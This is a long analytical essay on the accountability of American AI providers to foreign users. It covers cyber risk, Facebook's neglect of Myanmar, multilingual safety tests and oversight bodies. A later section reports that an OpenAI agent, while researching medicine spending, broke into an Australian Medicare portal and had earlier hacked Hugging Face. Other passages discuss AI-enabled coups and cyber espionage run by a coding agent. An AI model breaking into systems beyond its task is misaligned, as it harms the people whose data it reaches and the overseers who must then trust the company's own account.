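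In September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating for cyber security, "Critical", which none of its earlier models had received. It restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that such warnings partly serve to attract attention and investment, though a company that restricts its product also gives up some sales.

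Simulated networks are easier to attack than well-run real ones. The network in AISI's test had weak defences, and the NCSC says that attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect. In the espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent, AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but the group, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, got into only a few of its targets. The model also invented results, so its operators had to check them.

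Most of the group's tools were simple and openly available, but a few people could get more work done than before. That matters more to a small country than a brilliant new technique would, because attackers with limited staff used to concentrate on the richest targets.

### A defender without the best tools

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country that depends on foreign AI can be exposed both to cyberattacks and to losing the AI it uses to defend against them. In 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals attacked its government's computers with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. If, a few years from now, Costa Rica were using an American model to search its tax and health systems for flaws and the United States withdrew it, the government's defenders would lose their best tool while the attacks continued. The criminals would lose very little, because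 they could download an open-weight model and train away its safeguards, or get closed models through ordinary commercial accounts.

If the criminals use an open-weight model, however, Costa Rica can download the same one. The cutoff puts the defenders behind only if attackers can still use a closed model that the defenders can't, or if defence needs a better model than attack does. The first seems plausible, since criminals will lie about who they are to get access and a finance ministry presumably won't. The second is harder to judge. An attacker needs only one way in, while the ministry has to find and fix every serious flaw. But the ministry can give the model its own source code and records, which an attacker would first have to steal.

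Some defensive work also helps people who never had access to the model. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite that only attackers had known about, and developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. SQLite is database software used in almost every smartphone, so the fix protected phones in Costa Rica as well as in California. But people in California have little reason to examine software that the Costa Rican tax office wrote for itself.

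Woodward and Rogoyski describe the danger as a future one, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. A poor country would almost certainly gain more protection today by fixing these than by training a model. They also accept that older models can sort through logs and rank flaws by urgency, and that AI's cyber abilities might level off. Much of their evidence comes from one company's report on the misuse of its own model, which nobody has independently verified, and their main example of denial is the single episode in June.

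### Whether superiority would be decisive

Military superiority is decisive when a state could defeat another quickly, with losses it would accept, and both sides know it. The United States came close to such superiority between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. It still could not get the Soviet Union to leave Eastern Europe, and in 1948 the Soviets blockaded West Berlin. A large lead in weapons may not make others obey if using the weapons seems unthinkable or the other side cares more about the outcome.

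Nuclear weapons, which nine countries have, now make such superiority harder to achieve. To threaten China's survival safely, the United States would need to destroy or intercept nearly every Chinese warhead. AI might someday help find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, but a president would have to trust it enough to risk American cities on its accuracy. Tests on simulated company networks provide almost no evidence about whether AI could do this reliably enough.

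Nuclear deterrence works best against invasion and nuclear attack. The political scientist Glenn Snyder noted in the 1960s that a stable nuclear balance could make smaller conflicts more likely, because neither side expects them to escalate. China, for example, would not start a nuclear war over an American agency reading its officials' email. Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally that has promised to use them on their behalf.

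A lead may also disappear as other countries copy the technology. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely given up by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that controls on AI may fail in the same way, but they argue that controls fail slowly and that a country locked out for a year or two suffers in the meantime. Even a country that copied a model overnight would need years to build the drones and factories and train the officers that make it useful in war.

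Ukraine's experience in 2022 is a reason to doubt that a cyber attack alone would be decisive. Russia's attack on satellite modems succeeded in disrupting communications, but Ukraine brought in a replacement within days, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

American courts and Congress can restrain the president, and this sometimes helps foreigners. In 1973 Congress cut off money for the bombing of Cambodia, but only after the bombing had gone on for years. The Anthropic cases are less reassuring for foreigners. Judge Lin protected a company's right to criticise the government, and the appeals court resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Neither court had to consider the interests of Venezuelans or Iranians.

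### An ally, a rival and a non-aligned state

American military AI helps protect Poland. On 27 November 2026, Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that analyses battlefield data and helps to identify targets. The American military and NATO also use it. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, Poland's defence minister said that no European supplier could match it and that Poland would "hold all the tools and all the keys".

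The newsletter is sceptical about the keys, since keeping the servers in Poland does not settle who updates the software or what happens when the contract ends. France's domestic intelligence service has decided to replace Palantir with a French supplier. Both countries may be right, because Poland borders Russia and Ukraine and a weaker system could harm it more than dependence would, while France is farther away and has its own nuclear weapons. But the United States can still threaten an ally. In January 2025, Trump would not rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, another NATO member.

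China is the main target of American controls and has the best means of resisting them. It has nuclear weapons and its own frontier developers, so an American lead in AI would have to be enormous to be decisive. But the Chinese state can protect ordinary people and companies from American force much better than it can get them access to American models, and they are still cut off. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude.

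Indonesia has no nuclear weapons and no treaty under which a great power would defend it. The United States has little reason to attack or threaten it, so Indonesians are probably safer from deliberate American force than the Chinese are. But if the United States used its superiority against Indonesia, little would stop it. Indonesia also has no alliance to invoke if it needs a restricted American model to defend its networks.

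For now, better use of ordinary tools would help Indonesia more than access to frontier AI. In June 2024, ransomware disabled a national data centre and disrupted immigration checks at airports. Most of the affected data had no backup.

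## Neglect of foreign users

Platforms harmed foreigners mostly through inattention. Facebook was not hostile to the Rohingya, but for years it employed almost nobody who could read what other people in Myanmar were writing about them.

### Myanmar and the leaked documents

In mid-2014 Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). In a Reuters investigation, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, Stecklow (2018) reported that there were two in early 2015. Before that, most of the people reviewing Burmese posts spoke English. By 2022 Facebook had still not disclosed how many Burmese speakers it had during the violence of 2017, which drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. In April 2018 its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told American senators that it was hiring dozens more.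 At the time it had five for 18 million users, according to a book that Amnesty International cites. In June the company claimed to have added dozens over the previous two years. The counts may differ because Facebook used contractors as well as its own staff.

Reporting a post often did no good. A United Nations fact-finding mission four times reported a post that called a human rights defender a traitor and drew comments urging people to kill him. Each time, Facebook replied that the post broke none of its rules. Facebook removed it several weeks later, after the mission got help from a contact inside the company.

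In August 2018, a day after Reuters published its findings, Facebook admitted it had been "too slow", NDTV reported. It hired more reviewers, but a researcher quoted in Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy* put the total at about 99, or one for every 202,000 users, against a global average of one for every 115,000. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements in Burmese that contained hate speech against the Rohingya, and Facebook accepted them all.

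This is strong evidence of neglect, but it is harder to say how much violence the neglect caused. The UN mission called the link between hate speech and attacks "more than circumstantial", while according to an assessment that Facebook commissioned, nobody fully understood the relationship. The army had hundreds of people running fake accounts and might have overwhelmed even a much larger team of moderators. Amnesty itself doubts that better moderation would have been enough, because Facebook's algorithms promoted posts that provoked a reaction.

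Documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, suggest that Myanmar was not unusual. According to the best-known figure, 87% of one part of Facebook's work on misinformation in 2020 went to the United States, although only about a tenth of daily users lived in North America. Accounts differ on what the 87% measures. The New York Times described it as the budget for time spent classifying misinformation, NZ Herald calls it the budget for developing detection algorithms, and the National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021), citing The Atlantic, refers to staff hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports another summary from 2020, which gave the United States 84%. The exact share is uncertain, and the American election that year may have raised it, but all these accounts describe a similar imbalance.

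A company spokesman replied that the 87% left out Facebook's outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked abroad. Sissons and Isaac (2021) defended the company more fully in *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk*. They wrote that more than 40,000 people worked on safety and security, that moderators covered over 70 languages, 12 of them new that year, and that the company reassessed every six months which countries were most at risk. They did not break down the 40,000 by country or language, which Haugen wanted Facebook to do publicly.

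### Why Facebook spent so little

A simple inequality helps explain this. Facebook has a financial reason to build protection for users in a given language when Nr + P > F. Here N is the number of people who use Facebook in that language, r is the revenue it expects to lose per user if it protects them badly, P is the cost of any political trouble that follows, and F is the cost of building the protection.

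F was high because each language needed its own tools. Platformer's *The tier list* reports that after Facebook made a country a priority, it typically took a year to build classifiers (programs that flag likely hate speech) and improve enforcement. A classifier costs roughly the same to build whether two million or two hundred million people speak the language. Burmese was also harder than most languages because Facebook's systems had trouble reading the fonts that many people used. In 2020 the company had no misinformation classifiers in Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, although it considered all three at the highest risk.

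r was low because advertisers paid little to reach poor people. In the last quarter of 2014, Facebook earned about $9 per user in the United States and Canada, compared with $1.27 in Asia and the Pacific, according to Quartz. The Logic reports that the United States and Canada still provided nearly half of Facebook's revenue in the second quarter of 2021.

Foreign users also put little pressure on Facebook. Critics cited by the BBC say that the company concentrated on American posts because most of the pressure on its leaders came from the United States. When riots broke out in Mandalay in 2014, Myanmar's authorities reportedly tried several times to reach Facebook, then gave up and blocked it in the city. American senators could question Zuckerberg in person, and he made his promise about Burmese speakers to them. Takhshid (2021), in *Regulating Social Media in the Global South*, adds that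 some governments may not want to defend their citizens' interests against platforms. In Myanmar, the army and senior officials spread much of the hatred themselves.

Low revenue doesn't fully explain the neglect of foreign users. If a tenth of users brought in half the revenue, each brought in about nine times as much as a user elsewhere. But if that tenth also got 87% of the work on misinformation, each got about 60 times as much of that work as a user elsewhere. Facebook could also have afforded more reviewers. If the 99 reviewers in Myanmar cost $50,000 each, their total cost would have been about 0.03% of the company's 2017 profit of $15.9 billion.

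Facebook gave some foreign countries high priority. When it ranked countries for election protection at the end of 2019, it put Brazil and India in the top tier with the United States. Users there brought in far less revenue than Americans did, but they were so numerous that the cost per user was small. Even so, an internal study of India found that much inflammatory material went unflagged because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. Miranda Sissons, the company's human rights director, told Platformer that it allocated resources in line with UN principles, which ask companies to consider how severe a harm is. Facebook did have to put some countries first, but outsiders could not check how it chose them.

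### AI in many languages

An AI provider does not have to build a separate model for each language. When a model is trained on text in many languages, some of what it learns in English carries over to Swahili.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects that human translators had put into over a dozen languages. GPT-5 scored about 91% in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba. GPT-4o, released the year before, had scored about 62% in Yoruba. Much of the improvement probably came from a better model overall, with little work aimed at Yoruba.

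Harder tests show larger gaps. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. AI translated the questions and experts checked them. Accuracy differed by up to 24.3% between languages with a lot of written training material and those with little. Newer models have probably closed some of this gap. But both exams were first written in English, so a good score in Swahili doesn't mean a model can answer questions about Tanzanian land law.

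Users of some languages have also paid more for the same service, because older systems broke Indian languages into many small tokens. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it said that a sample text in Gujarati needed 4.4 times fewer tokens than before. A Gujarati business paying by the token had therefore been spending several times more than it needed to. OpenAI fixed this for a group of languages at once, whereas Facebook had to build classifiers one language at a time.

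### Who pays the provider

A business usually pays the same price per token wherever it is, so a law firm in Nairobi brings the provider as much revenue as a Chicago firm that uses the model equally. If the model drafts bad contracts in Swahili, the Nairobi firm can switch to another provider. AI providers will therefore probably neglect paying foreign customers less than social platforms have neglected their foreign users.

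People with free accounts are in a weaker position. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. If advertising eventually funds free accounts everywhere, a user in Yangon may bring in a small fraction of the revenue that a user in Chicago does, as on social platforms.

Payment also protects only the people who pay. If a political party in Myanmar used a model to write ten thousand posts against a minority, the party would be the customer, and the people targeted would be foreigners who had never bought anything from the provider. Improving the model's Burmese would only make the posts more persuasive.

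### Safety tests in few languages

Building a model that works in Burmese has become cheaper, but checking that it behaves safely in Burmese still takes separate work. Somebody has to write or translate the test questions, and a person who knows the language and the country has to judge the answers.

Researchers have published little on the safety of language models in languages other than English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 at leading language technology conferences and workshops. It found that even widely spoken languages other than English got very little attention and were seldom studied on their own. Companies may test more languages than academics write about, so the review is better evidence of what is publicly known than of what providers do privately.

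Governments have started testing AI safeguards in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute, with participants from countries including Japan, Kenya, France and Britain. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of AI graders also varied, so human speakers had to check their judgments. The exercise doesn't show how the best closed models would do, because it covered only two open-weight ones.

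A foreigner who finds a problem may struggle to report it. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, observes that technology companies tend to keep their policy and responsible-AI teams at headquarters, while regional offices mostly handle business. Someone in Lagos who complains about harm from an algorithm may reach an employee whose job has nothing to do with such harm.

Some tests protect foreigners even if the testers never considered them. A safeguard that stops a model from helping to design a virus is as useful to people in Kenya as to Americans, provided it also works in Swahili. But testers may miss risks that depend on local knowledge. An evaluator in San Francisco, for example, may not know which rumour could start a riot in Ethiopia.

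Outsiders will also find it harder to prove neglect. Reuters and researchers at Berkeley could collect more than 1,000 hateful posts from Myanmar because the posts were public on Facebook. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so if a model helped people in Myanmar plan attacks on a minority, activists might see only the attacks.

### Coups in countries that nobody is studying

Overthrowing a government usually takes many people, and some of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials. The paper focuses mainly on the countries and companies that lead in AI.

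But such coups might come first in developing countries. Providers know most about threats to democracy at home, and Anthropic's surveillance limit, as the appeals court quoted it, covers only Americans. A model that refuses to help overturn an American election may not recognise a similar plan in Malawi, where the plan could depend on a detail of electoral law. Courts and newspapers in some of these countries are also easier to intimidate. A foreign company or government may even welcome the plotters in exchange for promised access to minerals. Once the methods had worked in one country, others could copy them elsewhere, eventually including in the United States.

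In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political rivals, which Huawei denied. AI could let rulers do more of this spying without needing many informers. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and even more informers for a population of 16 million. A small government that could never afford such a force might be able to pay for a model that reads everyone's messages.

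The prediction about coups is less convincing. Soldiers in Niger and Gabon overthrew their governments in 2023 without advanced AI, so plotters in similar countries may gain little from it. AI could replace disloyal soldiers only where machines already do much of the fighting, and that may happen first in rich countries. Methods tried on a weak state also might not work on one with stronger courts and a larger army.

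Providers have given poorer countries some attention. OpenAI has reported banning accounts that produced comments about Rwanda's 2024 election. It also banned a group, which it linked to a marketing company in the Philippines, that wrote comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. In both cases, the company could see its customers' requests. But a provider cannot monitor an open-weight model running on a government's own servers, so better-informed providers would not help people whose rulers use one.

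A provider may also notice misuse and do nothing about it. Facebook's study of India traced inflammatory posts to the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation with ties to the government, but proposed no sanctions because of "political sensitivities". An AI provider that sold its services to the same government would risk more revenue by offending it.

### When foreigners attract attention

Guatemalans would have been better off if the US government had given them less attention in 1954, when the CIA organised the overthrow of their president, Jacobo Árbenz. His land reform had taken unused land from the American-owned United Fruit Company, and historians disagree about how much the company's interests mattered compared with the US government's fear of communism.

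Platform users rarely had this problem with the company itself, because Facebook had no strategic interest in a shopkeeper in Yangon. But American officials have considerable interest in a chip engineer in Shenzhen, and an AI provider may know what she is working on. In June 2026 the Commerce Department excluded people from two models because of their nationality. A provider can obey such an order however well it serves its customers in Mandarin.

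Attention from the home state can also affect the model. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported on code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. About 19% of the code had security flaws when the requests contained nothing politically sensitive, compared with 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. A programmer in Tibet would have had no easy way to notice the difference. CrowdStrike suggested that the increase might be an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. The company sells security products, so independent researchers should repeat the test.

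More attention from a provider therefore has both benefits and risks for foreign users. If a Kenyan opposition party wants OpenAI to catch government propagandists, OpenAI has to be able to examine what Kenyans ask its models. The party's own drafts would be on the same servers, and an American court could order OpenAI to hand them over.

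## Accountability without the power to sanction

Kenyans would want some way to hold an AI provider accountable, whether it ignores them or watches them too closely. Platforms often did explain their actions. Facebook published figures on the posts it removed, paid for outside reviews and set up the Oversight Board, but none of this let a foreigner punish the company.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor, such as a company, answers to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or the press. The actor must tell the forum what it did and why. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from just handing over information. The forum doesn't have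 to punish anyone as long as it could, much as Pettit's master dominates without interfering.

Quasi-accountability lacks this last part, the consequences. Its distinction from full accountability is blurred, because Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence. But bad publicity spreads unevenly across borders. A scandal in Lagos does little harm to an American company unless Nigerian customers leave or American newspapers cover it.

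It also matters who is entitled to hold an actor to account. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane give two possible answers in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005): the people who entrusted the actor with its power, or the people its decisions affect. Meta's shareholders have the first kind of claim, while a Burmese user has only the second, which rests on something like the all-affected principle and which usually no institution backs.

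### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta built an institution that foreigners could use. The Oversight Board began taking cases in October 2020, and most of its roughly twenty members come from outside the United States. Meta chose the first four co-chairs and helped them pick the other original members. The Board now proposes new members itself, and the trustees of a separate trust appoint them. The trustees may not remove members for their rulings.

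Meta put $130 million into the trust that funds its Oversight Board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. It cannot take the money back, but it decides whether to give more. The two sums total $280 million, about fifteen hours of Meta's 2024 revenue.

The Board's binding power covers individual posts and accounts. If it rules that a post should come down or go back up, Meta has promised to comply unless that would break the law. The Board can only make recommendations on broader matters, such as the wording of a rule or moderator staffing for a language. Meta must answer these recommendations in public but may reject them.

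A case from Cambodia shows the difference. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, told his opponents in a speech streamed on Facebook that they could face the courts or a beating. Meta left the video up because it considered it newsworthy. In June the Board ordered the company to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed it, more than five months after the speech, but in August declined to suspend him. By then Cambodia had held an election without the main opposition party, and its government had barred the Board's members from the country. The Board had given Cambodians an explanation and a favourable judgement, but Meta only had to remove one video.

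The Board's recommendations sometimes change what Meta does. In 2021, after a case about an Egyptian user who had shared an Al Jazeera news report, the Board asked for an independent review of moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. The reviewers Meta commissioned found that the company had wrongly removed too much Arabic content and had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew, which it then introduced. Palestinians and Israelis had no vote over Meta, but some of them probably got better moderation because of the Board, even though it could not have forced the change.

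The Board has also had trouble getting information. Facebook's cross-check programme shielded prominent accounts from ordinary moderation. In 2021, after Haugen's documents revealed the programme's scale, the Board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about it.

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech worldwide. In April the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and asked it to examine the effects on human rights, but the new rules stayed. Later that year Meta asked the Board which countries to leave out if it extended user-written notes, its replacement for fact-checkers, beyond the United States. It did not ask whether to make the change at all. In December 2025 the Board said it had made more than 300 recommendations since it began and that Meta had acted on about three-quarters of them.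 That count gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a change in how Meta handles heads of government. In January 2026 the Board took up its first case about a permanently disabled account, which widened its work but gave it no more power over policy.

### Published rules and public consultations

No AI company has an equivalent of the Board, but several publish the rules their models are supposed to follow. OpenAI has had a Model Spec since 2024, and in January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude that gives reasons for its contents. Platforms published rules for users, whereas these documents mainly set rules for the company's own product. A reader in Nairobi can therefore compare Claude's behaviour with what Anthropic said it should do. If she finds a breach, she can write about it, but no forum has to hear her complaint, and Anthropic can rewrite the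 document.

Foreigners can also learn from system cards, the reports companies publish when they release models. Outsiders learned how well GPT-5 did in Yoruba from its system card. But the company chooses most of the tests and decides what counts as safe enough. British MPs heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

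Some companies have also asked the public what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and it put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained a small model on each constitution and found that the one trained on the public's version was somewhat less biased and about equally capable. The following year it added a principle from this exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for Claude 3.

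Foreigners had no part in this, because the organisers wanted a sample that represented the United States. In August 2025, OpenAI went further and asked roughly 1,000 people in a range of countries to compare a model's answers to contested questions, then checked their preferences against its Model Spec. It changed the spec in some places and postponed or rejected other suggestions.

That gave some foreigners a limited hearing. A sample of 1,000 that matched the world's population would contain about seven Kenyans. OpenAI also chose the questions, which concerned how a model should answer. It did not ask whether an agent in training should have access to the internet, or whether the company should leave a country if the US government wanted it to. The planner Sherry Arnstein argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that consultation is tokenism when the people consulted have no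 assurance that anyone will act on their views. OpenAI did a little better, since it explained which suggestions it had turned down, but participants who disliked the explanation had no further recourse.

### Testers with access

Foreign governments can now examine AI in ways that critics of platforms could not. AISI has tested models from leading American companies before release, and can sometimes run them with the safeguards off. Researchers studying Facebook had to work from outside the company, sometimes without its approval. In 2021 the company disabled the accounts of a New York University team collecting data on political advertisements, and in 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists had used to follow how posts spread.

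AISI's access depends on the companies' consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, says that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give it access before release, disclose incidents or act when they disagree with it about safety. The MPs want a separate regulator that could pause risky training, prohibit deployment and suspend services. They also note that most of the leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator would find it much harder to stop a training run abroad than to stop a model's sale in Britain.

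For now AISI resembles the Oversight Board, but with better information and less authority, since Meta has at least promised to obey the Board's decisions about posts. AISI answers to British ministers, so it has some claim to speak for British people. A Kenyan learns only what AISI publishes, but can also benefit if a developer fixes a flaw AISI found.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Such evaluators could observe a model during training rather than only test it shortly before release. How much they add to accountability depends on who picks them, whom they may tell and what happens if the company ignores them. Former employees told British MPs that contracts and money discourage staff from raising concerns, and embedded evaluators might face similar pressure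 if the company paid them.

Nationality is another difficulty. Under another order like the June directive, a Kenyan or British evaluator could lose access to the model she was checking. Foreign governments would then depend on American evaluators to tell them what was going on.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026 Canberra time (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had told the agent to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to ABC Color's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026). The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government e-mails and text messages, reports that the agent had first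 tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, while the company was reviewing old training and evaluation runs after learning that its agents had hacked the American technology firm Hugging Face. OpenAI told nobody for at least 29 days. At 2:42 a.m. Canberra time on 10 September, it e-mailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office did not find out until nine days after the e-mail arrived. Altman had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

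The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in late September and raised it at the United Nations. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he promised immediate notice of future breaches, more monitoring during training and a review of agents' tests back to November 2025. He said the company had learned to inform people even when it knew only part of the story. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026) reports that he also described the disclosure as voluntary and supported making such reports compulsory. Anthropic testified that it had found no similar breaches of its own.

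Altman declined to appear. Mark Zuckerberg had also stayed away in November 2018, sending a vice-president when legislators from nine countries met in London to question him about Facebook. An Australian committee can demand answers from people in Australia, but it has little power over a chief executive who stays in California.

Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) describes the committee's 12 October letter to Albanese. The committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies, and early access to new models for security agencies as a condition of letting companies train in Australia. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. It also accepted all 18 recommendations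 of a rapid review, including one to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by one's own AI model, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains.

The review was mainly about the government itself. Its official title, in the prime minister's department's *Terms of Reference*, refers to "Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident". The review recommends that officials consider reporting deadlines but creates no duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). That duty would come from legislation, which the government expects to introduce in early 2027, and it has given no date for the rules to take effect, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*.

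The parliamentary committee's final report followed around 24 November, with 46 recommendations. *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman dated 2 December, notes that the recommendations do not change current law.

### What Australians got

By December, Australians had received information, but late and on OpenAI's terms. Nobody at Services Australia seems to have noticed the intrusion until staff read the e-mail. Australians also still had no settled account of what the agent had seen. In the e-mail, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords, but ABC Color reported from the hearing that it viewed some. Both accounts agree that OpenAI found no access to individual patients' records, but this is the company's finding about its own agent.

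They also got an explanation and a judgement, but no penalty. Kwon answered questions in public, and Albanese called the incident completely unacceptable. Some Australian experts wanted a prosecution, and Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. HeadTopics, an aggregator and so a weaker source, reports that the Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Services Australia, the victim, could presumably have reported one.

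The government had reasons to be gentle. Albanese considered the direct effects minor, and no patient seems to have lost anything. Australia also wants American AI companies to invest there. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes the government as trying to punish poor safety without driving investment away. It is awkward for a government to sanction a company whose investment it wants, and it would probably be harder for a poorer country that wanted a data centre.

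Still, OpenAI had to apologise in Sydney and may face new regulation. Whether this counts as a consequence in Bovens' sense depends on how much a company seeking government customers fears embarrassment. This was enough to get promises from OpenAI, but another company may have concluded that a breach leads only to brief embarrassment.

The committee's proposals would fill some of the gaps. The embedded evaluators it proposes would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems. It suggests that companies training offshore could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. A rule that applied only to models trained in Australia might not have covered the agent, because it was running in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation environment.

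The committee also recommends barring regulators from basing penalties on what companies must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. Aviation authorities make a similar bargain with pilots who report their own mistakes. Both arrangements give up some of the power to sanction in return for better information. That seems sensible when the incident would otherwise go unreported, but it makes independent investigation important, and most of the evidence about an offshore training run is on the company's computers.

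### Decisions nobody can see

When Facebook removed a post, its author usually knew. She could save a copy, show it to a journalist and compare it with posts that Facebook had left up. An AI company's decisions often leave no such evidence. A hospital can see that a model refuses to check its software for flaws, but it can't easily tell whether the refusal comes from a general safeguard, an agreement with a government or a mistake. People whose data an agent has read may see no sign of it. Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose an incident like the one at Medicare, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

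Governments also keep information secret. Washington and Anthropic settled the June suspension in private. Australia has published the rapid review's recommendations but withheld the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how the agent got in could help the next attacker. But an Australian who wants to know whether the government handled the breach well must rely on Marles, who says the report shows that the country's protections are good.

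Almost 100 pages of e-mails and texts became public on 23 November only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. They showed delays by both the government and OpenAI. People in a country without an independent parliament would have had to trust what the government and OpenAI told them.

Technical access therefore helps governments more than it helps their citizens. Facebook's critics had poor access to its ranking algorithm but could publish whatever they found. AISI can learn things about a model that those critics never learned about the algorithm, but testers who have signed confidentiality agreements may have to keep the worst findings from the public.

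### Whether weak forums are worth having

The case for weak forums is that they create standards people can use later. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union and its allies promised to respect human rights, though the act was not legally binding and no court could enforce it. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague formed groups to record violations. Many of them went to prison, but their governments found it harder to claim that human rights were a purely internal matter. Kwon's promise of immediate notice could work in the same way, because any parliament could quote it if OpenAI again took a month to report a breach.

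Critics reply that a company gains legitimacy from such forums while giving up little. Whenever someone proposes a law, the company can point to a board, a consultation or a published constitution, and users may believe that somebody is in charge. The forum can also absorb the effort of people who would otherwise campaign for something stronger. A Cambodian activist who spends months on an appeal to the Oversight Board and wins gets one video removed, but the prime minister remains on Facebook.

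Both effects are real, and which is larger seems to depend on who created the forum. Meta wrote the Oversight Board's charter, and after more than five years the Board still cannot make its policy recommendations binding. The Australian committee had no power to fine OpenAI either, but it belongs to a parliament that can pass laws. Within five weeks of the hearing, the government had announced a regulator with the power to impose penalties. Kwon had supported compulsory reporting before the announcement, which is easier to do when a law is likely anyway.

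AISI and the embedded evaluators fall in between. A government created AISI, but it can enter a company only by invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI offered to admit the evaluators, and so far only a promise obliges them to continue. If a law required companies to admit the evaluators and let the evaluators report to foreign governments, a regulator in Canberra might learn of the next breach in days rather than months, but it would still need a penalty it could threaten a company in California with.

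## The leverage of host states

A government with no authority over a company's headquarters can still threaten to shut the company out of its market. This gives it leverage, the ability to change someone's conduct by a threat that is both costly to them and believable. A threat to block a service works under two conditions:

1. The company would lose more from the block than from complying.
2. The state would gain more from compliance than it would lose from the block and from any retaliation by the home state.

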